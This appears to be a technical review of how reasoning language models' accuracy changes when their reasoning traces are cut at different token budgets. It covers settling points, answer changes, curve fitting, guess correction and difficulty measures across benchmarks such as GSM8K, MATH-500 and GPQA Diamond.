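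The accuracy a model can get by guessing also differs between benchmarks. GSM8K answers are numbers, and a model that has not worked one out will rarely guess it. On multiple-choice questions, random guesses are right 25% of the time with four options and 10% with ten. If a model guessed evenly on a GPQA Diamond question, its curve would start at 0.25, above Brown and colleagues' boundary of 0.18 for hard questions. It would fall below that boundary only if the model favoured a particular wrong option. This is one reason why a flat line near zero on GSM8K has no direct counterpart in the multiple-choice results.

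Ballon and colleagues measured the accuracy of five Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models after each tenth of the reasoning trace. The ranges below give the lowest and highest values among the five models.

| Benchmark | No reasoning | Complete trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30.8% to 42.3% | 49.0% to 73.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.4% to 50.4% | 61.1% to 79.4% |

Accuracy generally rose throughout the trace, most steeply over the last 40%. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy dropped over the last 10% because a formatting problem pushed its forced answers towards option A.

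The late rise is compatible with the early gains found by token count, because a percentage axis doesn't show differences in trace length. In Carlon and colleagues' curve for MMLU-Pro, each 100 tokens added about 1.9 percentage points of accuracy up to 512 tokens, 0.7 points from there to 2,048, and 0.1 points from there to 8,192. A 400-token trace that reaches the correct answer at token 350 improves near the end of a percentage axis, but before 512 tokens on a token axis. If many traces are short, average accuracy by token count rises early even though the correct answer tends to arrive late within each trace.

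A late rise within the trace is not universal, since most MATH-500 traces in the *Settle* experiment settled on a correct answer early.

Ballon and colleagues also checked that the rise depends on the content of the traces, not just their length. Complete traces raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 points over no reasoning, depending on the model and benchmark. The same number of random tokens changed accuracy by −3.9 to +4.2 points. Reasoning copied from a different question mostly did harm, changing accuracy by −18.4 to +3.0 points. The original tokens in shuffled order raised accuracy by 0.3 to 10.8 points. Some of the benefit may therefore come from individual words or numbers in the trace, but most of it requires reasoning about the right question in the right order.

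In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH-500 was essentially flat from 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested, up to unlimited reasoning. Accuracy on AIME never stabilised. The GSM8K result looks very different from Brown and colleagues' curves, in which accuracy on medium questions was still improving at 256 tokens.

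Differences between models could explain this, as could how much a model can write after the cut. Brown and colleagues' closing text opens an answer box, so the model has to give the number immediately. A model allowed to write a full response can finish the calculation there, as the distilled Llama model did in Dong and colleagues' GSM8K runs. Its curve would then be flat even if the question needs several steps, because much of the work happens outside the budget.

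### Difficulty labels from outside the curves

Some benchmarks label their own questions by difficulty, which avoids the circularity. SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from many disciplines, marks each question as easy, middle or hard. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy at 1,500 tokens with accuracy after complete traces, using about 167 questions from each level and averaging over their seven models.

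| SuperGPQA level | Forced at 1,500 tokens | Complete traces | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 67.5% | 69.1% | 1.6 |
| Middle | 63.1% | 67.7% | 4.6 |
| Hard | 45.4% | 61.0% | 15.6 |

As in the GSM8K groups, accuracy gets close to its final level sooner on easier questions. Unlike in Brown and colleagues' hard group, however, accuracy on the hard questions does not stay near the bottom. At 1,500 tokens, the models were 22.1 points less accurate on hard questions than on easy ones, but this gap shrank by nearly two thirds, to 8.1 points, once they had finished reasoning.

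Traces for hard questions were also much longer. A run cut at 1,500 tokens used 52.5% as many tokens as a complete run on easy questions and 19.0% as many on hard ones. Wang and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and it has only one trace per model for each question. Difficulty also overlaps with subject, since 157 of the 167 hard questions are in science or engineering, where long calculations could explain part of the late gain.

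In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) plotted accuracy against token budget by difficulty level for MATH-500, whose problems are rated from Level 1 to Level 5. They tested two 32-billion-parameter models, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and the model from *s1*, at every multiple of 500 tokens up to 16,000. Accuracy on Level 1 problems quickly neared its ceiling and peaked at about 1,000 tokens, while accuracy on Level 5 problems kept improving until about 7,500.

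On AIME, a harder competition, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 37.8% at 2,000, 46.5% at 4,000, 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000. Its accuracy at 500 tokens was about half its accuracy at 12,000.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues used budget forcing as in *s1* and prolonged any trace that would have ended before the budget, so these are not pure early-stopping curves. The peak at 1,000 tokens may therefore show where prolonging the reasoning stopped helping, and a pure early-stopping curve could stay level from there. The early part of the rise is more reliable evidence, because most traces at small budgets are still running when they are cut off. Like the SuperGPQA figures, it supports the conclusion that accuracy keeps improving for longer on harder problems.

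Some questions seem to stay out of a model's reach however long it reasons, at least within the ranges that researchers have tried. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared longer and shorter traces that the model had ended on its own for the same question. Accuracy was low at every length on the hardest questions and high at almost every length on easy ones. Length mattered mainly for questions that the model solved some of the time, where accuracy was highest for traces about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter. A short trace that the model chose to end is not the same as the beginning of a long one, so these results cannot show where a forced-answer curve would rise.

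A low ceiling and a late rise are also separate properties, as two of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks illustrate. One of them, MedXpertQA, is a set of expert-level medical questions.

| Benchmark | Traces finished by 1,500 tokens | Forced at 1,500 tokens | Complete traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 36% | 72.9% | 88.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 36% | 47.5% | 48.9% |

Averaged over the seven models, the same share of traces had finished by the cut on GPQA Diamond and MedXpertQA, so the remaining reasoning had an equal chance to change the results. Letting it run to the end added 15.4 points of accuracy on GPQA Diamond but only 1.4 on MedXpertQA, even though the models got about half of the MedXpertQA questions wrong and some wrote long traces (the median for Qwen3.8 Flash was 7,833 tokens).

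Wang and colleagues also gave partial traces to Jev, a separate model that picks one of the listed options without writing any text. On MedXpertQA, text from the first tenth of a trace raised Jev's accuracy by 8.6 points over seeing the question alone. On GPQA Diamond, text from the first tenth lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while text from the end raised it by 10.9. The useful part of the reasoning therefore appears to come early on the medical questions and late on the science questions. Medical questions may depend more on recalling the right facts, which a model either does at the outset or not at all, while physics and chemistry questions may depend more on calculations that take many steps.

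## Does a gradual curve mean that the answer improves gradually?

A gradual curve does not show that the answer improves gradually, because averaging sudden changes can also produce a smooth curve. Brown and colleagues' average for medium GSM8K questions rose steadily from 16 tokens to 256. In Allen's trace, however, the forced answer changed directly from wrong to right. If the answers in other traces change the same way but at different budgets, the average rises a little at each of those budgets.

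### Sudden changes that average to a smooth curve

Suppose that the forced answer in each trace is correct from its settling point onwards, and that before this point the model guesses and is right with probability g. Let F(b) be the share of traces that have settled by budget b. All of these are correct, and so is a fraction g of the others, which gives

p(b) = F(b) + g(1 − F(b)).

The right-hand side equals g + (1 − g)F(b), so the curve has the shape of F, rescaled to lie between g and 1. The more traces settle around a given budget, the steeper the curve is there.

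For example, take ten traces that settle after 60, 110, 150, 190, 240, 300, 380, 480, 620 and 900 tokens.

| Budget | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 700 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(b), which is also p(b) if g = 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| p(b) if g = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

No trace here improves gradually, although both rows look like steady improvement with diminishing returns. Each trace's answer is no better than a guess until the trace settles, and is always right afterwards.

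Averaging over questions smooths the curve further. Suppose two questions have curves of the form p(b) = b⁴ / (b⁴ + h⁴), with h = 200 for one and h = 800 for the other.

| Budget | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with h = 200 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question with h = 800 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

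For each question, the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.25 to 0.75 when the budget grows by a factor of about 1.7. The budget must grow by a factor of four for the average to rise by the same amount, so the average curve is much shallower than either question's curve.

The settling-point model assumes that a trace never changes from a correct answer to a wrong one, which is only roughly true. One Qwen3-4B trace in *Settle* gave the correct answer to a pie-chart problem, 107 degrees, after 1,235 tokens. It later changed to 106, and didn't settle on 107 until token 1,573. Across 498 MATH-500 traces, 7% of the 12,013 correct forced answers were followed by a wrong one later in the same trace.

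### Gradual build-up can give the same curve

Alternatively, evidence for the correct answer may build up throughout each trace, so that s(R, b), the probability of a correct forced answer from trace R, rises gradually. Suppose all ten traces in the first example improve together, and each has a 0.6 chance of a correct answer at 300 tokens. In the sudden version with g = 0, six traces are certain to be right at that point and four are certain to be wrong. Both versions give p(300) = 0.6, and they can agree at every other budget too, so we cannot distinguish them by measuring p(b), however precisely.

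Repeated answers from the same cut can distinguish sudden changes from a gradual build-up. If an experimenter draws eight answers from each trace at 300 tokens, the sudden version gives eight correct answers in six traces and none in the other four, while the gradual version gives about five in every trace. For a single question, let s be the probability that an answer from a given trace is correct, and p the average of s over traces. The variance of s between traces, V, and the average of s(1 − s), W, always add up to p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here. If the changes are sudden, V is 0.24 and W is zero, and the reverse holds if the build-up is identical in every trace. Real traces may well lie in between.

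A settling point doesn't show that the model reached its answer suddenly, because the greedy answer can switch abruptly while the underlying probability changes gradually. Suppose a question has two options, and the probability of the correct one rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over a trace. The greedy answer changes once, when the probability passes 0.5, so a record of the forced answers would show a single jump from wrong to right.

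An experimenter has to record the probabilities themselves along the trace to see the difference. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) did this for four-option questions with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using the scores of the option letters. It kept a letter's score only if the letter was among the 20 most likely next tokens, so very unlikely options can be missing.

The number of answer changes per trace is weaker evidence, because both versions can produce several changes. A slow build-up could produce a burst of them while two answers have nearly equal probabilities. The sudden version allows at most one change if the model doesn't guess, but guessing before it settles on an answer would produce more, spread over the whole period before it settles.

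### Jumps within individual traces

*Oops, Wait* (2026) cut individual traces at successive positions, recorded the probability of the answer at each, and often found a sudden increase instead of the expected smooth one. It reports such jumps consistently when the model arrives at the correct answer.

The method for locating a jump compares the average probability over the four steps before each position with the average over the four steps after it, and picks the position with the largest increase. With a little noise, even a perfectly steady climb has a largest increase, so the method picks a position in every rising trace. The evidence for suddenness therefore depends on how much of the rise happens at that position.

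*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) separates sudden climbs from gradual ones by letting the model continue 50 times from each step of a trace and counting the correct endings. It classifies only traces that begin without a clear majority of correct endings (at least 32 of the 50) and finish with one. The climb is sudden if a single step contributes at least half of the difference between the lowest and highest counts, and gradual otherwise.

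This rule concerns the chance of eventual success, but it would also work for the forced answer. It depends on how long the steps are. If a rise spans only two steps, at least half of it must happen in one of them, so long steps make gradual progress look sudden.

Averages can also preserve sudden changes if the traces are lined up at the change instead of at their first token. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,200 traces on mathematics, coding and science problems. They lined up the traces at the point where the model first derived its final answer, then averaged its confidence in the next token around that point. Average confidence peaked sharply there and dropped immediately afterwards, a pattern that was hard to see in any single trace. This is only indirect evidence of a jump in accuracy, because a model that has just finished a calculation can be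 sure which number to write next even if the number is wrong.

Nagle and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect, token by token, whether the final answer had already appeared. In their examples from MATH-500 and HumanEval, a coding benchmark, its output stayed low and then rose abruptly. The transitions were less sharp on AIME 2025 and GPQA. Part of the abruptness comes from the training, because the labels switch from 0 to 1 at a single token. The softer transitions could mean that progress is more gradual on hard problems, or just that the right position is harder for the classifier to detect.

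### How often does the answer change?

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of a trace and counted how often the answer changed. The tasks were multiple-choice questions with four options, mathematics problems with a single-token answer, writing a search query, and choosing a tool from a list. Because many changes were brief, they repeated the count on a smoothed record, in which a new answer registers only once it has held for a set number of sentences. The results below are for Qwen3-4B.

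| Task | Traces | Answer never changes | Changes per trace | Changes after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,000 | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Mathematics | 500 | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Search query | 1,000 | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Tool choice | 1,000 | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Answers changed in only 32% of queries overall, but the rate varied widely by task. On mathematics, the answer changed at least once in about 81% of traces. Tool choice lowered the average because the model nearly always kept its first pick.

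Traces whose answer never changes do not contribute to the rise of a curve. If the answer is right, they raise the lowest accuracy the curve can have, and if it is wrong, they reduce the highest accuracy it can reach. On the multiple-choice questions, any rise with the budget therefore had to come from the other 41% of traces.

After smoothing, the mathematics traces had 1.64 changes on average, which is not far from the single change in the settling-point model. But smoothing removes short-lived answers, and there were many of them. On average, a mathematics trace left an answer and returned to it within a few sentences 3.4 times. This could happen if two answers were almost equally probable and each new sentence changed which was more probable, which would fit gradual build-up better than a sudden change from ignorance to certainty. The model could equally have been guessing. The counts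 do not distinguish between these explanations because they do not include how close the competing answers were in probability.

Datta and colleagues counted more changes per trace on harder benchmarks, with 10.9 on GPQA Diamond and 14.3 on AIME 2026. After smoothing, the counts were 1.5 and 2.1.

### When do answers settle?

Estimates of when answers settle range from the first few sentences to almost the end of the trace. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) also forced a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to answer after every sentence. For each trace, they recorded the point at which the answer stopped changing, as a fraction of the trace's sentences.

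The most common value varied with the task, from close to 0 on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, to about 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500 and about 0.9 on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024. Liu and Wang summarise the mathematics results differently, saying that answers typically settle after 60% of the steps. This is compatible with a peak at 0.8 if many traces settle much earlier.

Even on a single benchmark, MATH-500, published figures vary widely.

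| Study | What it locates | Result on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| *Settle* | First position from which every forced answer is correct | Median 21% of the way through, among the 87.8% of traces that have one |
| Liu and Wang | First sentence after which the forced answer stays the same | Most often about 80% of the way through |
| *ESTAR* | Whether the forced answer matches the final one at a given moment | 71% of traces match at the halfway point |
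| Nagle and colleagues | First derivation of the final answer in the text | Within the first 70% of tokens in 93% of traces |

Much of the gap between 21% and 80% could come from trace length. In *Settle*, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 4,151 tokens per trace. Stopping each trace at its first lasting correct answer, or at the end if it had none, would have taken 1,704 tokens on average. Liu and Wang's model averaged 1,959 tokens on the 100 MATH-500 problems they tested, and 80% of that is about 1,570. The comparison is rough because multiplying the most common fraction by the average length need not give the average settling point. Still, it suggests that the two models took a similar number of tokens to settle, and that Qwen3-4B then continued for much longer.

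The two studies also include different traces. The 21% median leaves out the 12.2% of traces that never reached a lasting correct answer before the end, while Liu and Wang include traces that settle on a wrong answer. Models tested the same way differed less. In *Settle*, the median was 19% for Qwen3-8B and 32% for Nemotron-Nano-8B, whose traces were shorter.

The spacing of the checkpoints matters because one brief change near the end moves the settling point later. *Settle* used at most 40 checkpoints per trace, or roughly one every 100 tokens for a trace of average length, so it could miss changes that a check after every sentence would catch. Datta and colleagues' smoothing, which altered only the rule for counting a change, shows how sensitive the result is to such changes. On AIME 2026, 16.4% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change in the raw record and 32.9% after the last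 change in the smoothed one. On GPQA Diamond, the share rose from 45.7% to 59.8%.

The remaining figures in the table don't measure settling. *ESTAR* counts a match even if the answer changes again later, so at most 71% of traces had settled by halfway.

Nagle and colleagues located the first derivation by having another language model read the trace, without forcing any answers. A forced answer can be right before the derivation appears in the text, because the model guessed or did a calculation it has not written out. It can also change after the derivation if the model reconsiders its result. Nagle and colleagues checked 30 positions by hand and found that 29 followed a real derivation. In their training data, the procedure failed on about a quarter of the traces. These had a median length of 5,691 tokens, versus 3,037 for the rest, so the method may work best on traces that reach their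 answer directly.

### A settled answer can be wrong

In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a model settles on a wrong answer. Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90. Each year it grows seven lemons, which he sells for $1.50 each, and costs $3 to water and feed. The question is how many years it will take before he starts earning money on the tree. The model divides $90 by the yearly profit of $7.50, gets 12, double-checks its work and answers 12. But after 12 years Carlos has only recovered his $90, so he starts earning money in the 13th. Liu and Wang use this trace to illustrate redundant reasoning, and the double-checking was redundant in that it left the wrong answer unchanged.

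The settling-point model can include such traces. If W(b) is now the share of traces that have settled on a wrong answer by budget b, then

p(b) = F(b) + g(1 − F(b) − W(b)).

Once every trace has settled, the last term disappears and the curve stays at the final value of F. A low, flat curve may therefore come from traces that settled long ago on wrong answers.

Settling on a wrong answer seems to be common on very hard questions. Datta and colleagues measured an accuracy of 5.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions from many disciplines. In 39.2% of traces, the forced answer never changed. Even if every correct answer came from one of those traces, about a third of all traces would have kept the same wrong answer throughout. Settled wrong answers were much rarer in the traces *Settle* used for training, which came from 50 mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty.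 In 58 of those 1,000 traces, the forced answer settled on a wrong answer before the end and didn't change again.

A model can also repeat a wrong answer for a while and then change it. Liu and Wang tested a rule that stops the reasoning once the forced answer has stayed the same for ten sentences in a row. On NaturalQuestions, the rule raised the distilled Qwen model's accuracy from 35.0% to 38.4%. On MATH-500, it cut accuracy from 91% to 55%, which suggests that the model often gave the same wrong answer ten times in a row on problems that it would have solved with more reasoning.

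## What does a curve say about how difficult a question is?

A question can be hard for a model because the solution takes many tokens, or because a large share of the model's traces never reach the right answer however long they run. A whole curve can often distinguish these two causes, but accuracy at a single budget cannot. Labels based on that accuracy have the same limitation, including the easy, medium and hard groups that Brown and colleagues made from accuracy at 256 tokens.

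### Four numbers that describe a curve

Four numbers are enough to describe most curves that rise and then level off:

p(b) = p₀ + (p∞ − p₀) / (1 + (h/b)^k)

This formula is a four-parameter logistic function of log b. Its curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each doubling of the budget covers the same distance.

| Parameter | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p₀ | Floor | Accuracy with no reasoning, whether from knowledge, guessing or unwritten calculation |
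| h | Halfway budget | Tokens needed to get halfway from floor to ceiling |
| k | Steepness | How narrow the range of budgets is in which most of the rise happens |
| p∞ | Ceiling | Accuracy once more tokens stop helping |

At the halfway budget h, accuracy has made half of its rise, so it need not be 0.5. If a curve rises from 0.2 to 0.6, its accuracy at h is 0.4. To take the curve from a quarter of its rise to three quarters, the budget must grow by a factor of 9^(1/k), where k is the steepness. That factor is 9 for k = 1, 3 for k = 2 and about 1.7 for k = 4. A low k can mean that the settling points are spread out or, in a benchmark average, that the questions differ.

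In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) fitted this formula, with a floor of 0, to the accuracy of five ordinary instruction-following models on four benchmarks. They capped the length of the whole response at seven values from 64 to 4,096 tokens. When they left out one cap and predicted the accuracy there from the other caps, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for a power law, which rises fastest at the start and has no S shape.

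| Model and benchmark | Ceiling | Halfway budget | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 87.4% | 256 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 67.6% | 433 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH-500 | 40.2% | 226 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MATH-500 | 75.3% | 459 | 2.4 |

Even at its ceiling, Gemma-2-9B solved only about 40% of the MATH-500 problems, and those were probably the ones with short solutions. Its halfway budget alone is therefore misleading, because it makes MATH-500 look easier for Gemma-2-9B than for the newer and larger Gemma-3-12B, and even slightly easier than school mathematics is for Qwen2.5-7B.

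### When the formula does not fit

On a flat curve, the floor and the ceiling are equal, so h and k drop out of the formula and any values of h and k fit equally well. The halfway budget that fitting software still outputs is therefore meaningless.

Very steep curves cause a similar problem. For Gemma-3-12B on CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions, the fitted steepness k was 8.6. The curve passed within about 0.7 points of the measured values but missed values left out of the fit by 12.4 points, which Nguyen, Gupta and Le attribute to overfitting. At that steepness, a 29% increase in the budget takes the curve from a quarter to three quarters of its rise. The researchers doubled the cap each time, so most of the rise could happen between two neighbouring measurements.

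The formula also can only produce a curve that rises throughout or falls throughout, so no choice of parameters can reproduce a dip or a peak. If the curve falls, the fit puts the "ceiling" below the floor. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) shows a dip on MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images. Accuracy was 68.9% without thinking, 61.6% with 1,024 thinking tokens, 67.7% with about 2,000 and 76.0% with about 16,000. A logistic fitted to all the points would hide the early drop, although the first figure comes from a separate no-thinking mode and may not belong on the same curve.

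### Correcting for guesses

On multiple-choice questions, some correct answers are luck. Suppose that by budget b the model can work out the answer in a share x(b) of its traces, and that in the others it picks evenly among N options. Then

p(b) = x(b) + (1 − x(b)) / N,

and solving for x(b) gives

x(b) = (p(b) − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

With four options and an accuracy of 0.40, x is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. Out of 100 traces, the model has worked out the answer in 20 and guesses in 80. A quarter of the guesses are right, so 40 answers are correct. With ten options, the same accuracy gives x = 0.33.

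The correction changes how Ballon and colleagues' results compare across benchmarks. The GPQA Diamond questions they used have four options, and the MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten. The ranges cover five models.

| Benchmark | No reasoning | Corrected | Complete trace | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30.8% to 42.3% | 8% to 23% | 49.0% to 73.1% | 32% to 64% |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.4% to 50.4% | 34% to 45% | 61.1% to 79.4% | 57% to 77% |

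Before the correction, the floors on the two benchmarks are 8 to 10 points apart. Afterwards they are 22 to 26 points apart, so the models know far less about the GPQA Diamond questions at the outset than the raw floors suggest. (Some MMLU-Pro questions have fewer than ten options, which makes its corrected values slightly too high.)

The correction stretches the vertical axis evenly, so it changes the floor and the ceiling but not the halfway budget or the steepness. It does matter for any fixed boundary, because a raw accuracy of 0.5 on a four-option question corresponds to a corrected value of only 0.33.

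Real models do not guess evenly. A model that rules out two of four options and picks between the rest is right half the time, so the formula gives x = 1/3, as if the model knew the answer in a third of its traces. A model drawn to one particular wrong option can score below chance. With four options, an accuracy of 0.10 gives x = −0.20, which is impossible for a share but useful as a warning. Qwen3-8B's drift towards option A would raise its score on questions whose correct answer is A and lower it on the rest, unless the experimenter shuffles the options between traces. Another check is the share of wrong answers that go to the most common wrong option. With four options, this share ranges from one third for even guessing to 1 for a model that always makes the same mistake.

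### Two questions with the same score

In a made-up example, a model answers two questions correctly 40% of the time each at 256 tokens. The flat question has a floor of 0.10, a ceiling of 0.40, a halfway budget of 20 tokens and a steepness of 4. The climbing question has a floor of 0, a ceiling of 0.95, a halfway budget of 300 tokens and a steepness of 2.

| Budget | 0 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
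|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat question | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Climbing question | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Both questions would count as medium under Brown and colleagues' boundaries of 0.18 and 0.84. Doubling the budget to 512 tokens adds 31 percentage points on the climbing question and nothing on the flat one. For the flat question, the tokens would be more useful in separate attempts if someone can check the answers. Four traces of 64 tokens use as many tokens as one of 256, and at least one of the four would be right 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴).

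An experimenter who stops measuring at 256 tokens can still tell the two questions apart by comparing that checkpoint with the previous one, at 128 tokens. Between them, one curve stays flat and the other rises by 25 points, far more than chance would produce with 100 traces.

A flat stretch is weaker evidence about what happens later. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer in 40% of traces, while a full calculation takes about 1,000 tokens. The curve would level off at 0.40 and then rise again. The four-parameter formula can describe only one rise, so a fit to the first 256 tokens would put the ceiling at 0.40.

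### Questions that stay unsolved

If a model never answers a question correctly, even at the largest budget tested, the curve does not show whether the model needs more tokens, the question is beyond it, or the reference answer is wrong.

The true probability p(b) may be above zero even when no trace gives a correct answer. With 100 traces, it could plausibly be as high as about 0.03, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. With eight traces, that limit is 0.31.

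As on GSM8K, a curve that rises slowly and a curve with a low ceiling can look alike at small budgets. For example, two questions might both have a floor of 0 and a steepness of 2, but one has a ceiling of 1 and a halfway budget of 700 tokens, while the other has a ceiling of 0.5 and a halfway budget of 495. At 256 tokens, the model is right 12% of the time on the first and 11% on the second, a difference too small to detect with 100 traces. At 8,192 tokens, it is right 99% of the time on the first and 50% on the second.

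If most traces are still running at the largest budget, more tokens might solve the question. If nearly all have ended with a wrong natural answer, a higher limit will change almost nothing, because the model already stops before reaching it. The low accuracy must then be due to the model's ability, the prompt or the reference answer.

A wrong reference answer can produce a curve of almost any shape. In Allen's age problem, only the first two forced answers were 99, his present age. If the answer key had listed 99 by mistake, the model would have scored 1 at those two budgets and 0 at all the others. Further reasoning would then have appeared to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

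The answer key may be wrong if many traces, preferably from different models, settle on the same "wrong" answer. This isn't proof, since models can share a mistake. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes another check. Test designers correlate test takers' scores on one question with their scores on the whole test, and consider removing the question if the correlation is low. If the key is wrong, strong models would do no better on the question than weak ones. The same is true of a sound question that every model fails, so someone still has to work through the problem.

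### Wordy models take longer to reach the same step

Suppose one model writes r times as many tokens as another for every step of the same solution. If p(b) is the concise model's curve, the wordy model's curve is p(b/r). On a logarithmic axis, the curve moves to the right but keeps the same floor, ceiling and steepness. The halfway budget is r times as large, although the question is no harder.

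Changing the prompt can have this effect within a single model. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, gave GPT-4o mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro with different instructions about how to write. The model averaged 586 tokens and 81% accuracy when asked to think step by step, 222 tokens and 79% when asked to use only numbers or equations, and 189 tokens and 79% when told not to use proper grammar. A change in writing style therefore removed about two thirds of the usual text and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

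In the fits by Nguyen, Gupta and Le, halfway budgets were also close to median response lengths. Qwen2.5-7B's halfway budget on GSM8K was 256 tokens, and its median response had 264. On MMLU-Pro the figures were 437 and 490. They capped whole responses, so accuracy at a given cap depends heavily on whether the solution fits, whereas a forced answer can come before the solution is complete. Even so, halfway budgets are safest to compare between questions when the model and prompt are the same, because wordiness then affects all the questions in much the same way.

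### How many tokens are enough?

Lee, Che and Peng propose measuring a question's difficulty by the smallest number of tokens needed to answer it correctly, which they call token complexity. They hypothesize that each question and model has a threshold τ, and that a response is correct if and only if it contains at least τ tokens. In the four-parameter formula, this means a floor of 0, a ceiling of 1, a halfway budget of τ and an infinitely steep rise.

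To estimate τ, they asked each question with 31 prompts that produced responses of different lengths, then chose the length threshold that best separated correct responses from wrong ones. For one MATH-500 problem, the threshold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 53 tokens, which misclassified only two of the 31 responses. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the thresholds correctly classified between 89.8% and 97.4% of responses on average.

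These percentages are somewhat inflated. Lee and colleagues tested each threshold on the same 31 responses they had used to choose it, and a question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, fits some threshold perfectly. The responses are also complete answers that the model wrote under instructions to be brief, whereas an early-stopping curve comes from cutting traces short without warning the model. When no response is correct, Lee and colleagues set τ to infinity, which again doesn't show whether the question needs more tokens, is beyond the model or has a faulty answer key.

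*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* defines the minimum sufficient budget as the smallest token budget at which accuracy reaches 95% of the model's unlimited-budget accuracy and stays there at all larger budgets. For both GSM8K and MATH-500, this is 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested, but the true value could be lower because accuracy was already flat at that point. AIME has no such budget because some traces never reached a conclusion.

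Applying several measures to the flat and climbing questions shows how much the choice matters.

| Measure | Flat question | Climbing question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 256 tokens | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy at full length | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Halfway budget | 20 | 300 |
| Budget for 95% of the ceiling | 39 | 1,308 |
| Budget for an accuracy of 0.5 | None | 316 |

The flat question is harder when measured by accuracy at full length or by the budget needed to reach 0.5 accuracy, but much easier when measured by the halfway budget or the minimum sufficient budget, because the model reaches its highest accuracy on it within 39 tokens. A benchmark that reports a sufficient budget should therefore also report the highest accuracy the model reaches.

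### Difficulty across many models

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a test taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Fuller versions add a parameter for guessing and one for discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates stronger test takers from weaker ones. If we plot the probability against ability, difficulty sets the curve's horizontal position and discrimination sets its slope, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains. An early-stopping curve has the same form, with log b in place of ability, log h in place of difficulty and k in place of discrimination.

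The comparison has empirical support, because extra reasoning raises measured ability. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) treated each combination of model and thinking level as a separate test taker on 820 problems. Gemma 4 31B had an ability of −0.85 with thinking disabled and 0.17 at the medium level. That difference of 1.02 units is large, since the leaderboard spans only a little more than three units.

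Difficulty for models often has little to do with what looks difficult to people. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of more than 4,000 models on each. Qwen3 models whose results were not used in the estimates also did worse on the questions rated harder. Kordi and colleagues then compared the ratings with signs of difficulty for humans, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length on MATH and 0.49 for the number of solution steps on GSM8K. The correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro. School grade was also a poor guide to difficulty for models.

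Difficulty levels for competition problems seem to work better. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) let Qwen3-8B write at most 512 tokens on each MATH problem. The model solved 85.1% of problems at Levels 1 and 2 but only 32.1% at Levels 4 and 5. The token limit probably accounts for part of this gap, because it cut off 566 of the 1,500 traces.

Even a difficulty rating based on thousands of models cannot give the difficulty of a question for one particular model. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) accounts for this by placing every model and question on a shared map. A model is more likely to answer a nearby question correctly than a distant one, even if the two have the same overall difficulty.

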